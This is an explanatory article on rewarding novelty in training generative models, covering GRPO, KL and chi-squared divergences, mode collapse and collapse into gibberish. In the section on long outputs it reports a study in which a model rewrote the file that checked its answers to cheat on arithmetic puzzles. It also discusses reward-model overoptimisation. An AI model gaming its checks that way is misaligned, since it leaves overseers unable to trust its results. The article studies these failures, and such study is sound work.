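# Novelty and surprise as rewards in training generative models, and how they can collapse into noise

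## Why a generator would be rewarded for novelty

A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a program that produces text, images, music or molecules after training on a large collection of existing ones. It is trained to imitate these examples, and a model that does this well mostly repeats what they already contain. Some researchers therefore train it further with a novelty reward, a score that rises as an output differs more from the data, from earlier outputs or from what the model would normally produce. But a string of random characters differs from ordinary writing more than almost anything else does, so a novelty reward used alone can ruin a language model by training it to produce gibberish.

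### Imitation, then reward

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021), in *Creativity and Machine Learning*, define a generative model as one meant to mimic the unknown process that produced its data, closely enough that its samples resemble that data. Language models do this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

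Eysenbach and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as the average log probability that the model gives to the training examples. If 60 of every 100 sentences beginning "The rain fell on the" continue with "roof" and one continues with "piano", the average is highest when the model gives "roof" 60 per cent and "piano" 1 per cent. Giving "piano" more than that takes probability from other words, which lowers the total for the other 99 sentences by more than it raises the score for the one. A model that imitates its data perfectly therefore produces unusual continuations exactly as often as they appear in the data.

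Reinforcement learning removes the data from the objective. The model being trained (the *generator* or *policy*, written π) produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and a training step makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The process then repeats with new outputs. Eysenbach and Zhang derive a simple version that is still a kind of imitation, in which the generator trains on its own samples, each weighted by its reward. This limits what the generator can learn from a reward, because an output it never samples is never rewarded, however high it would have scored.

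A common way of doing this with language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. Take the request "write a poem about rain". The generator writes four poems, and the scoring rule gives them 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. The average is 5 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.24. GRPO turns each score $R_i$ into an *advantage*:

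$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The four advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first two poems and lowers it for the other two, in proportion to the advantage. It also caps the gain from moving any one token's probability far in a single step. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that uses the same arithmetic but scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

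Because of the division, only differences within the group count. If all four scores are equal, the generator learns nothing from them. If three poems get 5.0 and the fourth gets 5.1, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, higher than that of the 8-point poem above. So when the poems are about equally good and only a tiny novelty bonus separates their scores, that bonus determines the whole training step.

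Developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), GRPO typically uses either the initial model or the one that has since trained on example answers for this copy. The probabilities that the copy assigns to outputs are the *reference distribution*, written π0. For example, if we consider only the poem's opening word and the copy opens 5 in 10,000 rain poems with "Gutters", the reference probability is 0.0005. If the generator, after some training, opens 20 in 10,000 that way, the *density ratio* π/π0 is 4, meaning the generator is now four times as likely as the copy to produce this opening.

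The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty* is the average logarithm of that ratio over the generator's outputs, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses and subtracted from the reward. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so with a weight of 0.1 the deduction for the "Gutters" poem is 0.14 points. The penalty keeps the generator near the copy. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this helps because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and optimizing a generator too hard for a proxy produces outputs that score well for the wrong reasons.

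### Novelty, surprise, diversity and value

A language model's poem about rain can disappoint a reader in several ways. It lacks novelty if somebody else has already written it, surprise if it is new but exactly what the reader expected, diversity if the model gave the same poem yesterday, and value if it is bad. People often treat novelty, surprise and diversity as the same thing.

Novelty is an output's distance from a collection of existing work, while surprise is its distance from what an observer expected, so an output can have one without the other. A model that answers with a seventeenth-century rain poem, word for word, may surprise a reader who expected a poem about puddles, but the poem is not new. A verse about silver drops whispering on the window pane surprises no one, even though its exact wording may be new.

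For language models, the usual proxy for surprise is *surprisal*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reference assigns to an output. The opening "Gutters", with a probability of 0.0005, has a surprisal of 7.6, while an opening with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7. If one frozen copy represents both the existing poems and the reader's expectations, the same number has to measure both novelty and surprise, which is probably part of why people confuse the two.

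Diversity is a property of a set of outputs. Fifty poems that describe rain as a tax inspector could each be unlike anything in print, but the set would not be diverse because they all share one idea. Fifty different poems copied from an anthology would be diverse but not novel. Value is whatever makes a poem worth having, such as its sense, its sound or a reader's approval. Fifty strings of random letters titled "Rain" would be novel, surprising and diverse, but they would have no value.

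Definitions of creativity exclude such strings by requiring value. Margaret Boden, whose criteria Franceschelli and Musolesi adopt, calls creativity "the ability to generate ideas or artifacts that are new, surprising and valuable". In 2012, the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger left out surprise and required originality and effectiveness, which psychologists call the standard definition. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention more than a hundred competing definitions, but say that those used to judge a product always include novelty and value.

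### How post-training narrows what models write

Developers rarely offer the public a language model straight after imitation training, when it is still a *base model*. Lambert divides the post-training that follows into three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers to instructions. Preference fine-tuning moves it towards answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then rewards correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics or code. The resulting model is far more useful than the base model, but it also repeats itself more.

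*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It follows one model through its whole training, which was possible because the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, released copies from every stage. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 of these copies on 15 tasks. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Two lines of Olmo that had gone through all three stages kept 38 and 34 per cent of the base model's diversity. In story-writing, the number of effectively different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge chose the post-trained stories over the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons.

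Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity more than reinforcement learning did. In the line that learned to reason step by step, fine-tuning on answers from only two other models removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity, and reinforcement learning then restored 4 percentage points. Versions that went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent, though their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Olmo's variant of GRPO has no KL penalty, so these figures are weak evidence about runs that use one. Losing some of the diversity also did no harm, because it was variety among incorrect answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than a tenth of the drop remained on one set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following format instructions.

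Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared different models instead of following one model through training. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were almost as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82.

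*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that this 0.8 is less striking than it looks. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a tone and roughly a length even when their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, pairs with different ideas (time as a river, time as a thief) passed 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. A real effect remains, since the pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, and "river" turned up in 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 other models. But neither team has a usable set of human answers to the same requests, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that faithfully copied human habits might produce much the same results.

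Random numbers avoid this difficulty because the right spread is known in advance. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of the language model Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, but the post-trained versions' answers deviated from an even spread by roughly ten times as much or more, and one version answered 7 most of the time.

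West and Potts also had people judge four-line poems on four topics, including the weather. The base model ranked first for originality on all four topics and first for pleasantness on none. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The sample was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests that preference fine-tuning would narrow a model partly because the training does not reward originality if the people whose choices steer it do not favour originality.

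*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) has the largest collection of machine poems, with 1.1 million generated by 16 post-trained models across 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. One family of models opened 16.8 per cent of its poems with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs made up between 31 and 50 per cent of all rhymes, against 12 per cent in 1,442 published human poems. That comparison is rough because the human collection is much smaller and covers a different mix of forms and topics. The study included no base models, so it cannot show when the narrowing began.

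Matthews and Hamilton found evidence that the models also produce rare rhymes. Even the model with the fewest rhymes produced 9,817 distinct pairs. This is encouraging for a novelty reward, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the generator sometimes produces.

It is less clear that reaching them takes training. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, and they did not test whether the metaphors were any better. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but they base this mainly on one change,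 switching off the model's written reasoning. I expect prompting to recover some of the lost variety with little effort, and a training reward to be worthwhile only where prompting falls short.

### Mode collapse and collapse into noise

This narrowing is called mode collapse, a term from earlier work on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe how the first network can end up producing only a small subset of what the real data contain. A language model in this state writes the same few poems again and again, though each may be very good. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, the problem persists because the default output looks polished and the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

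A novelty reward can make a generator collapse into noise, where its outputs score as novel but are worthless, and usually no two match. A reader can spot the problem from a single poem, but an automatic measure of diversity, which would catch mode collapse at once, may score the same outputs very highly. The frozen copy of the generator gives any particular string of random letters almost no probability, so when the generator starts to favour such strings, their density ratio (the generator's probability divided by the copy's) becomes enormous. A KL penalty would therefore discourage these strings strongly, whereas a reward for distance from the copy gives them a higher score than anything else the generator can write.

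## What KL and chi-squared pay for when used as rewards

To reward a generator for its distance from the frozen copy, a developer needs a formula for distance, and different formulas reward different outputs. Most of the formulas in use belong to one family, the *f-divergences*. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, define the family as

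$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,f(r), \qquad r=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where f is any convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) with f(1) = 0. For each possible output y, the developer takes the density ratio r, puts it through f, and averages the results using the copy's probabilities. If generator and copy agree on everything, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Any disagreement makes it positive.

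Setting f(r) = r log r gives the KL divergence. Since π0 times r is π, the sum becomes the average of log r over the generator's outputs. Setting f(r) = (r − 1)² gives Pearson's chi-squared divergence. Because probabilities sum to 1, expanding the square reduces the sum to the average of r over the generator's outputs, minus 1.

### From a divergence to a score for each output

A divergence is one number for a whole distribution, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each output. Calculus supplies it. If ∇ stands for the change produced by a small change in the generator's weights, then

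$$\nabla D_f=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,f'(r)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\sum_y \pi(y)\,f'(r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, and is closely related to the reward-weighted imitation that Eysenbach and Zhang derive. Its reward is f′(r), the slope of f at the output's density ratio r, which is log r + 1 for KL and 2(r − 1) for chi-squared. The "+ 1" has no effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and adding the same amount to every output's reward cannot raise them all.

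Suppose a rain poem has only three possible openings. The copy uses "Rain" 50 per cent of the time, "Silver" 40 per cent and "Puddles" 10 per cent, while the generator has drifted to 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

| Opening | Copy | Generator | Ratio r | KL reward, log r | Chi-squared reward, 2(r − 1) | Surprisal under the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Silver | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.5 | 0.92 |
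| Puddles | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 2.30 |

The KL divergence is 0.052 and the chi-squared divergence 0.125. Both rewards favour "Puddles", chi-squared more strongly.

The trainer has to treat the log ratio as a fixed score. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) compares ways of estimating KL during training, including one that fails. If a programmer puts the log ratio of the sampled outputs straight into the training objective and lets the software differentiate it, the KL estimate is right on average but its gradient averages to zero, so the term only adds noise.

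### At the start, every output scores the same

Training usually begins with the generator identical to its copy. Every density ratio is then 1, so every output gets the same reward, whether it is a cliché or a very strange line. The expected gradient is zero for every smooth f-divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum when the two models are identical.

The initial direction of training therefore has to come from something other than the reward. In a plain policy gradient that keeps KL's "+ 1", it comes from sampling noise, because the update slightly raises the probability of each sampled output and these increases do not cancel exactly in a finite batch. With chi-squared, the reward is exactly zero at the start, so the first movement has to come from elsewhere, such as another reward used alongside it.

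Once the generator has moved away from the reference, the reward pushes it further in the same direction. Zhang and Ba use a standard approximation in which the gradient of KL near the reference is proportional to the distance the weights have moved. They study KL as a penalty, which pulls the generator back towards the reference. Using KL as a reward reverses the sign, so it pushes the generator away, and more strongly the further it has moved. If the displacement grows by 1 per cent a step, it takes about 70 steps to double and 460 to grow a hundredfold, so the generator could seem barely to change for a long time and then change quickly.

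GRPO removes the slow start, but in an unhelpful way. Dividing by the spread of each group's scores magnifies tiny differences, so one poem with a ratio of 1.0001 among three with a ratio of 1 gets the same advantage as if its ratio were 100. Chance differences in the first few batches can then steer training at full strength. Some developers leave out the division, as Damani, Puri and colleagues did in *Right in the Right Way* (2026). Without it, a divergence reward would start slowly again.

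### Rewarding what the generator already overproduces

A reward for distance from the copy favours outputs that the generator makes more often than the copy does. These outputs need not be rare. Suppose an early batch happens to raise "Silver" from 40 to 44 per cent, and the other two openings shrink in proportion. "Silver" then has a ratio of 1.1 and receives a reward of 0.10 under KL or 0.20 under chi-squared. "Puddles", which is four times rarer in the copy, has a ratio of 0.93 and receives −0.07 or −0.13. The next step raises "Silver" again, so a reward meant for novelty trains the model to use a cliché more often.

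The ratio can rise further for rare outputs. The generator cannot use an opening more than 100 per cent of the time, so the ratio for "Silver" can never exceed 2.5, while the ratio for "Puddles" can reach 10. This difference strongly affects where training ends, but it does not affect the first step.

Plain surprisal, minus the logarithm of the copy's probability, behaves differently because the generator's own probability does not enter into it. At the start it gives "Rain" 0.69, "Silver" 0.92 and "Puddles" 2.30, against an average of 0.94. The first update therefore raises "Puddles" and lowers "Rain", with no need for an accident to break the tie. The two rewards are closely related:

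$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\big[-\log\pi_0(y)\big]-\big[-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

KL's reward is the output's surprisal under the copy minus its surprisal under the generator, and at the start these cancel. Averaged over many outputs, the surprisal under the generator is the generator's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its outputs are. So a generator can raise its KL divergence either by writing things that are improbable under the copy or by writing fewer different things, which is mode collapse. KL therefore rewards mode collapse directly. Surprisal neither directly rewards mode collapse nor discourages it, since "Puddles" still receives 2.30 even when every poem begins with it.

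### Long outputs and enormous ratios

When the probability ratio is near 1, KL and chi-squared differ by little more than a factor of two. They differ far more over long outputs, because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Suppose the generator assigns each token in a 200-token poem 1.1 times the probability that the copy does. No single token looks unusual, but the log ratios add up to 19 and the ratios multiply to 190 million.

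The table lists four such poems and the advantages that GRPO would calculate from each reward. Within each poem, every token has the same ratio.

| Ratio per token | Log ratio of the poem | Ratio of the poem | Advantage under KL | Advantage under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 19.1 | 190 million | +1.52 | +1.73 |
| 1.05 | 9.8 | 17,300 | +0.22 | −0.58 |
| 1.02 | 4.0 | 52 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
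| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | −1.14 | −0.58 |

KL gives the four poems graded scores. Chi-squared reinforces only the most extreme poem. The poem in the second row has moved a long way from the copy, but it is pushed down exactly as hard as the one that has not moved. GRPO's division does limit the size of the step. Without it, in a plain policy gradient, the first poem would weigh about 11,000 times as much as the second.

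The same arithmetic makes chi-squared very hard to measure. Suppose a generator produces an output with a ratio of 190 million once in every 10,000 attempts, and otherwise writes almost exactly as the copy does. Its true chi-squared divergence is about 19,000. But nine out of ten batches of 1,000 outputs will miss the rare output and give an estimate near zero, while the tenth will give 190,000 or more. The reward would vary enormously between batches, and most updates would carry no information about the distance the developer is trying to increase. The KL divergence of the same generator is about 0.002, and a batch that contains the rare output barely changes the estimate.

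A developer can avoid the product by scoring each token separately. Zhang and Ba compare the token and sequence versions of KL. The sequence version gives each token the sum of the log ratios for that token and all later ones, while the token version gives it only its own log ratio. They prefer the token version for long reasoning problems with reliable rewards, where KL serves as a penalty. As a novelty reward, however, the token version would give an ordinary first line no credit for setting up an unusual poem, such as one in which rain is a tax inspector.

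Whichever version the developer chooses, the ratio depends on how improbable the tokens are, which need not match the differences a person would care about. Damani and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that it could also "solve" by rewriting the file that checked its answer. With the usual correctness reward, it cheated in more than 96 per cent of cases, whether the KL penalty was absent, weak or ten times stronger. They argue that the KL divergence stays small because the cheating answers reuse many of the same tokens and local patterns as honest ones. A KL reward would presumably also be small for a large change of idea that took few improbable tokens to express.

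### Which way round the divergence runs

The KL discussed so far, D(π‖π0), averages over the generator's outputs. KL is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives D(π0‖π), which averages over the copy's outputs. Wu and colleagues list it with f(r) = −log r, so the reward for each output is −1/r, which is always negative. The reward is −1 at a ratio of 1 and −0.25 at a ratio of 4, but it is −100 for an output that the generator makes a hundred times less often than the copy does.

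D(π0‖π) is close to useless as a novelty reward, because the generator can raise it without limit just by ceasing to write something the copy still writes. Suppose the generator stops opening poems with "Silver" and opens those poems with "Rain" instead. It has lost one of its three openings and produced nothing new, yet D(π0‖π) is now infinite, because the copy still uses an opening that has zero probability under the generator. D(π‖π0) is 0.53, well below the 2.30 that the generator could reach by always writing "Puddles". In practice a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but the divergence keeps growing as the probability approaches zero.

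Developers can easily choose this direction by accident. The KL term in standard GRPO uses an estimator that Zhang and Ba call K3. Its average value is D(π‖π0), as intended, but when the software differentiates it, the result is the gradient of D(π0‖π). This does limited harm in a penalty, since both directions pull the generator back toward π0. But a developer who made GRPO's penalty weight negative to reward novelty would mostly be training the model to stop producing familiar outputs.

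### Rewards with a ceiling

Some f-divergences are bounded. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it never exceeds 1. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two. The table uses the formulas from Wu and colleagues and shows the reward each one gives at four density ratios.

| Divergence | Reward f′(r) | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 190 million |
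|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, D(π‖π0) | log r + 1 | 0.31 | 1.69 | 3.30 | 20.1 |
| Chi-squared | 2(r − 1) | −1 | 2 | 18 | 380 million |
| KL, D(π0‖π) | −1/r | −2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | almost 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2r/(1 + r)) | −0.41 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | ½ if r > 1, otherwise −½ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An output ten times likelier under the generator than under the copy already earns 86 per cent of the Jensen–Shannon maximum, and total variation gives the full reward to any output that is likelier under the generator at all. Because both rewards are capped, one extreme poem can no longer swamp a batch. But once the generator writes only things that the copy would practically never write, every output earns the maximum and the gradient vanishes, as it did at the start. Capping the reward for distance does not help distinguish a brilliant line from a meaningless one,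 so a generator that has reached gibberish by then keeps producing it.

Damani and colleagues argue for bounded rewards in a different setting. They trained a language model, the generator, together with a *discriminator*, a second model that estimates the probability D that a text was written by a person. The generator received a reward based on D only if its output passed a check of correctness or quality. The mathematics is the same as for a novelty reward, although this reward moves the generator towards human writing instead of away from it. If the discriminator were perfect, the density ratio between human and machine text could be calculated from D, and each way of turning D into a reward corresponds to a different divergence.

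Damani and colleagues considered four rewards based on the discriminator's output, D. The log odds, log(D/(1 − D)), correspond to KL and are unbounded in both directions. Two others, based on the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences, are bounded below but not above. The Jensen–Shannon reward does have an upper bound when it rewards moving away from a distribution rather than closer to it. Only D stays between 0 and 1, and they used it throughout. They argue that unbounded rewards can destabilise training by making its gradient estimates vary too much. This argument is theoretical, as they ran no experiment comparing the four. Their training also needed several other precautions, including pausing the discriminator whenever its accuracy passed 80 per cent. A developer who wanted novelty could presumably reward 1 − D instead, which is also bounded.

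### Chi-squared as a penalty for straying

Chi-squared's steepness makes it an awkward measure of novelty but a useful penalty when a developer subtracts it from the reward. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) consider a language model that learns from a fixed collection of human judgements about the copy's answers. A reward model trained on those judgements is reliable only for answers like the ones people judged. As the generator moves away from such answers, it produces some that the reward model overrates, and Huang and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak to prevent this.

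The reason is that a single answer's probability can grow much more under KL alone than with a chi-squared penalty added. Let r be the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. A generator trained to convergence settles where f′(r), multiplied by the penalty's weight β, balances the answer's reward. Under KL, this makes log r proportional to the reward, so if rewards range from 0 to R, r can reach about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty limits r to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model mistakenly gives the top reward could become about 22,000 times likelier under KL, but only about 11 times likelier with chi-squared (both figures leave out constant factors).

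Huang and colleagues apply this to direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They replace log r in the original formula with r + log r. They keep the logarithm because chi-squared alone can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, where their derivation fails. They also prove that the resulting model does about as well as any alternative that the collected judgements cover adequately.

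A steep curve is safe in a penalty because the penalty lowers the ratio that triggered it. A ratio of 190 million produces a huge deduction, so the generator makes that output less often, the ratio falls and the deduction shrinks. In a reward, the same ratio produces a huge bonus, so the generator makes that output more often, which raises both the ratio and the bonus.

A more general reason to prefer chi-squared is that it limits how much the average of any score, such as a reward model's error, can shift when the developer replaces the copy with the generator. The shift is at most the score's standard deviation across the copy's outputs times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With a divergence of 4, no score's average can shift by more than two standard deviations. A developer can therefore use chi-squared to judge how far to trust, on the generator's outputs, a check made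 only on the copy's.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. They assume that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a correlation c with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. If gains are in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2. If the chi-squared divergence is 5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.8. If it is 29, the formula allows the true reward to have fallen by 1.5.

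The practical case for chi-squared over KL is weaker than the theoretical one. The experiments tested penalties in five settings, including a traffic simulator, a model of insulin dosing and a chatbot. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for human opinion. Its score started at 16.4 and fell to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between repeated KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less. In a small grid world about watering tomatoes, chi-squared scored clearly higher than KL, 9.2 to 7.1. In a pandemic simulation, the best result came from a KL penalty. Most of the large improvements in the four settings besides the chatbot came from a separate change: comparing how often the two policies reach each situation instead of only the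 actions they choose there.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead asked which policy does best if the true reward is the worst one consistent with the known correlation. Their objective also subtracts a chi-squared term, but only after removing the part of the divergence that the rise in the proxy accounts for. In the example above, with a divergence of 5, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.8 to 1.0. They report that their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five environments.

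These guarantees imply that rewarding chi-squared distance, rather than penalizing it, trains the generator to go where evidence gathered from the copy's outputs is least reliable. The same applies to any quality model trained on those outputs, so adding a learned quality score to the reward might therefore help least at the distances where it is needed most.

None of these papers tests chi-squared as a novelty reward for a generator, though some exploring agents maximise other measures of divergence from their own past. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its method samples a group of answers, splits them into those with above-average and below-average rewards, and trains the model in a way that estimates an f-divergence between the two sets. Pearson's chi-squared is one of the six divergences the paper lists. But the method separates good answers from bad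 ones and does not reward novelty.

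## Where training ends when novelty is the reward

The reward for an output determines the direction of the next training step, but it is harder to see where all the steps lead. It helps to take an example small enough to solve exactly and assume that training continues until no change can raise the objective further.

Suppose the frozen copy has only four possible responses to a request for a poem about rain. It writes a poem about a window 60 per cent of the time, a poem about puddles 30 per cent, a poem about rain as a tax inspector 9.99 per cent, and a string of random letters 0.01 per cent. The three poems are good and each have a value of 1, while the letters have a value of 0. All the figures for this example are calculated from the formulas and describe the result of perfect training, which real training may never reach.

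### Distance alone is greatest for the rarest output

Every f-divergence is a convex function of the generator's probabilities, so if a coin toss decides which of two generators writes each output, the combination's divergence from the copy is at most the average of the two generators' divergences. A generator that always writes the tax-inspector poem has a KL divergence of 2.30, and one that always writes the letters has 9.21. The average is 5.76, but choosing between them by coin toss gives 5.06.

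Every possible generator in the example is a mixture of four simple ones, each of which always writes the same output. Its divergence therefore cannot exceed the highest divergence among those four, so a generator maximizes divergence by always writing a single output. If that output is y, the KL divergence is −log π0(y) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/π0(y) − 1. Both are largest when y is the output the copy is least likely to write.

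| Output written every time | Copy's probability | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window poem | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Puddle poem | 0.3 | 1.20 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Tax-inspector poem | 0.0999 | 2.30 | 9.01 | 0.90 |
| Random letters | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 9,999 | 0.9999 |

Total variation hardly separates the tax-inspector poem from the letters, but it still puts the letters first.

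Training may not find this maximum, because each of the four simple generators is a local maximum. A generator that has collapsed onto the window poem has a KL divergence of only 0.51, yet adding a small share of any other output would lower it. The result depends on which output becomes most common early in training, so the same reward could produce mode collapse in one run and gibberish in another.

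### Adding value and a penalty

A developer would normally reward value as well and keep a KL penalty. Let λ be the weight of a bonus for surprisal and β the weight of the penalty. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(y)-\lambda\log\pi_0(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The bonus here is surprisal because a KL reward would only cancel part of the KL penalty. For example, a KL reward of weight 0.3 and a KL penalty of weight 1 add up to a penalty of weight 0.7. If the reward has the larger weight, the sum is a reward for distance, and the optimum is again a single output.

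A chi-squared reward does not cancel as neatly, and with β = 1, a weight of 0.0011 is enough to make the letters optimal. Writing them every time then earns a bonus of 11, more than the KL penalty of 9.2 and the lost value of 1 combined. Staying close to the copy would still be a local optimum, so a run could look safe for a long time.

With the surprisal bonus, the optimum has a simple formula. If moving a little probability from one output to another could raise J, the generator would not yet be at the optimum. So at the optimum, V − λ log π0 − β log(π/π0) must have the same value for every output. Solving for π gives

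$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1-\lambda/\beta}\;e^{V(y)/\beta}$$

This is a special case of a known result. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form for any reward R as π0 times exp(R/β), rescaled to sum to 1. The table shows how often the trained generator produces each output when β = 1.

| λ | Window poem | Puddle poem | Tax-inspector poem | Random letters |
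|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 47.2% | 33.4% | 19.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

Below λ = β, the bonus acts like a higher *sampling temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more even without training. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to a temperature of 2. (The match is approximate, because software applies temperature to one token at a time and the formula applies to whole outputs.) At λ = β, the exponent is zero and the copy's probabilities drop out. The three poems become equally likely, and their value alone makes them e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the letters. Above λ = β, the exponent is negative, so among outputs of equal value, the generator most often produces those that are least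 likely under the copy.

The tax-inspector poem, which is presumably what the developer wanted more of, never gets beyond about 30 per cent. Increasing the bonus mostly makes the letters more likely. Without a KL penalty, the optimum switches abruptly at λ = 0.145, from always producing the tax-inspector poem to always producing the letters.

### Why real text is less forgiving

The example has one gibberish string and three poems, but gibberish is far more common among all possible strings. Suppose a model chooses from 50,000 tokens, of which 50 would make sense at any given point. Then about 10^34 of the 10^94 possible 20-token strings make sense, so there are about 10^60 strings of gibberish for every sensible one.

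At λ = β, all sensible lines are equally likely, and with β = 1 each is 2.7 times as likely as any one gibberish string. But gibberish strings outnumber sensible lines by 10^60 to one, so almost all the output is gibberish. Gibberish takes over well before λ reaches β. Suppose it makes up 0.01 per cent of the copy's output, spread evenly over all possible strings (real errors are far less evenly spread). Then more than half of the trained generator's output is gibberish once λ passes about 0.07. For a 200-token poem, the threshold is about 0.007.

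Giving value more weight only moves the problem to longer outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β, and at that setting a value of 1 multiplies an output's odds by about 10^434. When λ = β, this easily outweighs the 10^60 gibberish strings per sensible line, but not the 10^600 per sensible 200-token poem. A bounded value term is therefore not safe in general, because the surprisal of gibberish and the number of gibberish strings both grow with length, while the value of a good poem stays at 1.

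Adding a value term does work if the developer also caps the novelty bonus below the value of a good output. No gibberish string can then outscore a poem, and gibberish makes up a smaller share of the generator's output than of the copy's, however many gibberish strings there are. The drawback is that all outputs novel enough to reach the cap get the same bonus, so training no longer favors a very unusual poem over a fairly unusual one.

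### Paying for novelty only when the output is good

A *value gate* gives the novelty bonus only to outputs that pass a test of value. In the rain example, the letters then get no reward, and their probability comes only from the 0.01 per cent the copy gives them. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the three poems get a third each and the letters 0.001 per cent. With λ = 2, the tax-inspector poem gets 67 per cent, the puddle poem 22, the window poem 11 and the letters 0.0002 per cent. Because the gate limits the novelty bonus to good outputs, a large λ now favours rare good outputs, as the developer hoped.

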